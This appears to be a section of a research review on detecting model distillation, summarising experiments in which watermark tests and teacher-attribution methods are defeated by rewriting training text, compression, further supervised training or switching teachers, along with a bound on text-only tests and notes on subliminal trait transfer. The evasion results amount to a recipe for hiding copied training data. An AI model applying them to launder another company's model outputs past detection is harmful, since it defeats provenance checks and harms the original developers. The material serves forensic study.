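Chang and colleagues tested whether rewriting a watermarked teacher's reasoning prevents their text-only test, WM-Basin, from detecting students trained on it. A Qwen model rewrote the reasoning mildly, moderately or aggressively, and the researchers trained 20 students on each version. The table shows how many students WM-Basin detected at a 5% false-positive rate. The one-token column covers only 15 students per row.

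| Rewriting | One-token watermark | Two-token watermark | Three-token watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mild | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate | 33% | 15% | 5% |
| Aggressive | 13% | 15% | 0% |

After moderate or aggressive rewriting, detection of the three-token watermark was no better than chance. Mild rewriting did more damage than the table suggests when the threshold is strict enough to support an accusation. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, it cut detection from 85% to 25%.

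Students trained on rewritten text solved more than 77% of a set of school mathematics problems on average, compared with 68% to 69% for those trained on the original text. This is the clearest published case of a student keeping its ability while a text-only test fails to detect the watermark. But the rewriting model could also do mathematics, so some of the students' ability may have come from it rather than from the watermarked teacher.

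Access to the student's weights helped only partly. Chang and colleagues fed the teacher's original traces into each student and checked whether its predictions favoured the watermark. At the same 5% rate, this detected 53% to 55% of students after moderate rewriting, but no more than 10% after aggressive rewriting. Using the rewritten traces raised detection to 87% to 100% after moderate rewriting and 33% to 55% after aggressive rewriting. Some students therefore still carried the watermark, but the teacher's owner could detect it only with the rewritten traces, which are the student developer's training data.

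These results concern watermarks, and it is unclear how other kinds of evidence would fare. Rawat and colleagues say they don't know whether their method would point to the original teacher, the model that rewrote its text, a mixture of the two or neither. If it pointed to the rewriting model, an investigator could correctly conclude that the student learned from that model's text but miss the company whose work the developer copied.

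### Compressing the student

Developers often compress a model to make it cheaper to run. Quantization stores each weight less precisely, and pruning sets some weights to zero. Chang and colleagues tried three kinds of quantization and three levels of pruning on 100 watermarked students.

Compression seriously weakened the watermark only when it also seriously damaged the student. Two of the six changes, 8-bit quantization and pruning 10% of the weights, left students with at least 90% of their original accuracy. Neither lowered WM-Basin's detection rate by more than three percentage points at any context length or threshold. The other four cut accuracy on school mathematics from about 71% to between 29% and 61%, and cut detection of the three-token watermark from 95% to between 25% and 82% at a 1% false-positive rate.

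### Training the student further

The effect of later training depends on its type. Chang and colleagues continued training their students with reinforcement learning or with supervised training on unwatermarked text. The table again shows WM-Basin's detection rate at a 5% false-positive rate.

| Later training | One-token watermark | Two-token watermark | Three-token watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
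| Reinforcement learning, each of three tasks | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Supervised training on more mathematics | 33% | 27% | 21% |
| Supervised training on other subjects | 3% | 4% | 6% |

Supervised training on other subjects reduced detection to chance, while the student models kept most of their mathematical ability. Their accuracy rose by 1 to 5 percentage points on school problems and fell by 1 to 4 on a harder set.

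The experiments are good evidence that the watermark stays readable after light reinforcement learning, but this result may not apply to commercial models. Reinforcement learning moved the students' weights only 1% to 9% as far as supervised training did, and accuracy on school mathematics changed by less than 3 points. A long commercial run could change a model far more.

#### Does the watermark remain in the weights?

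Chang and colleagues write that signs of the watermark remain in the student's weights after supervised training, even when they no longer show in its text. Their main evidence is the test that feeds the teacher's original traces into the student. At a 5% false-positive rate, this test still detected 92% to 100% of the students after supervised training.

The paper's appendix gives a more cautious interpretation of this result, which is that the student still remembers those particular traces, not that the watermark survives in the weights. In the same test on new prompts, detection fell by 41 to 87 percentage points, so the watermark may have stopped influencing most of what the student writes.

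If the suspect model memorized particular traces, the original model's owner could still find evidence of distillation by testing the suspect on logged answers. The owner would need access to the suspect's weights, and the test would work only if the suspect's developer hadn't rewritten the answers before training on them.

### When a second teacher replaces the first

Sentence patterns can also survive later training. Jang and colleagues measured them in 13 public series of checkpoints, whose students had learned from five teachers. In all 68 measurements after distillation, the student was closer to its teacher than it had been before. Of these, 42 were from checkpoints that had been trained further, mostly with reinforcement learning or on preferred answers.

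The same held for Dream-7B, which generates text by filling in masked words instead of working from left to right. It learned from both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and four models that others built from it still showed the influence of both. But the researchers already knew the teachers and had the earlier checkpoints, so the measurements don't show that an investigator without this information could have named the teachers.

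Training on another teacher's answers had a very different effect. Jang and colleagues continued training 18 students that had each learned from one teacher, using 800 answers from a different teacher. Each student had two alternative teachers, which gave 36 cases.

| Share of the second round completed | Cases in which SCOUT named the second teacher |
|---|---|
| 5% | 16 of 36 |
| 10% | 29 of 36 |
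| 15% | 33 of 36 |
| 25% or more | 36 of 36 |

Just 40 answers, 5% of the second round, changed SCOUT's conclusion in almost half of cases. The conclusion never changed for the 18 students that continued with their original teacher, so additional training alone doesn't explain the effect.

Correctly naming the second teacher doesn't show whether the first can still be identified. In a separate experiment with 18 cases, Jang and colleagues removed the second teacher from the candidate pool and ran SCOUT on the remaining three. SCOUT identified the first teacher in all 18 cases after 2% of the second round, in 15 after 5%, and in 6 by the end, the number expected from random guessing. The reference-based method also switched to the second teacher, naming it in 14 of the 18 cases by the end, even though it used a checkpoint of the student from before either round.

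The first teacher's trace became unreadable in this experiment, but it is less clear whether that teacher's contribution to the student's ability survived. When the second teacher was stronger, median accuracy rose by about 14 percentage points on both mathematics benchmarks. When it was weaker, accuracy fell by 11 points on one and 14 on the other. Jang and colleagues had no matching students trained only on the second teacher, so they couldn't separate the two teachers' contributions.

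These results also help explain why SCOUT could identify R1 as the teacher of all 12 later models in the earlier test. None of those models had been trained on a different teacher's answers after learning from R1.

### A limit on every text-only test

Jang and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to any test that uses only a model's current answers, including tests that nobody has invented yet. Suppose a suspect has one of two possible histories, with or without the teacher. A test says "with" whenever the collected answers fall into some set A. Let P₁(A) and P₂(A) be the probabilities of this under the first and second histories. The test's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on the two kinds of model, is

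½P₁(A) + ½[1 − P₂(A)] = ½ + ½[P₁(A) − P₂(A)].

The difference in the last bracket can't exceed the total variation distance, TV, which is the largest such difference for any possible set of answers. Therefore,

balanced accuracy ≤ (1 + TV) / 2.

If the total variation distance (TV) is 0.2, no test can exceed 60% accuracy. If the two histories produce identical distributions of answers, TV is zero and no test can do better than chance.

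The proof doesn't show that later training makes two histories this similar, and Jang and colleagues didn't estimate TV for their student models. TV is measured over all the answers the investigator collects, so if the histories differ even slightly, asking more questions can make them easier to tell apart. The limit doesn't apply to an investigator who also has account records, an earlier checkpoint or the suspect's weights.

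### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student model can still pick up traits from its teacher after everything that visibly points to the teacher has been removed from the training text. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examines an effect of this kind that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. Researchers instruct a teacher to love cats and then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They keep only the outputs that contain nothing but numbers and train a student on them. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes chooses cats.

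Cloud and colleagues found this effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. If students of other teachers pick up similar preferences, a developer could delete the teacher's name and characteristic phrases from the training text and still leave a trace that no reader would notice.

But Nief and colleagues found the effect too fragile for an investigator to rely on. A Qwen student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and 50.4% after training on numbers generated by a teacher model that preferred wolves. The rate reached 50.4% only when training and testing used the same system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation), and it fell to 12.9% with an empty one. The effect also depended on the LoRA rank and disappeared when the researchers trained all of the model's weights. A preference for dolphins didn't transfer at all.

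OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so Nief and colleagues couldn't examine the GPT results in the same way. In their main experiments, they also studied only one model family at a time, but the student in a distillation dispute usually has a different base model from its teacher.

Failing to find such a preference is therefore almost no evidence that a model wasn't distilled. The sentence patterns that SCOUT detects seem more robust, since Jang and colleagues found them in students whose weights they had trained in full.

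### How much a negative result should count

How far a negative result should lower suspicion depends on how often the test would have detected a real student in the same condition. Let π be the probability of distillation before the test, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate. After a negative result, the probability is

π(1 − d) / [π(1 − d) + (1 − π)(1 − f)].

Suppose the accusation is initially as likely to be true as false, so π is 50%, and f is 5%. The table gives the formula's results for four of the detection rates from the rewriting experiment.

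| How the developer prepared the training text | Detection rate | Probability of distillation after a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Mild rewriting, three-token watermark | 90% | 10% |
| Moderate rewriting, one-token watermark | 33% | 41% |
| Moderate rewriting, two-token watermark | 15% | 47% |
| Moderate rewriting, three-token watermark | 5% | 50% |

In the first row, a negative result is substantial evidence that the model didn't learn from the watermarked text. In the last row, it is no evidence, because the test flags models that learned from the text as often as models that didn't. An investigator who applied the 100% detection rate for unmodified text to all four cases would wrongly clear the model every time.

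A negative result also covers only the candidates that SCOUT compared, or the subject and key that WM-Basin tested.

To interpret a negative result, an investigator needs to know what the developer did to the model and its training text. If the developer discloses this, the investigator can put known students through the same steps and measure how many the test still detects. Otherwise, the detection rate that applies could be anywhere in the table, so a negative result can't clear the model.
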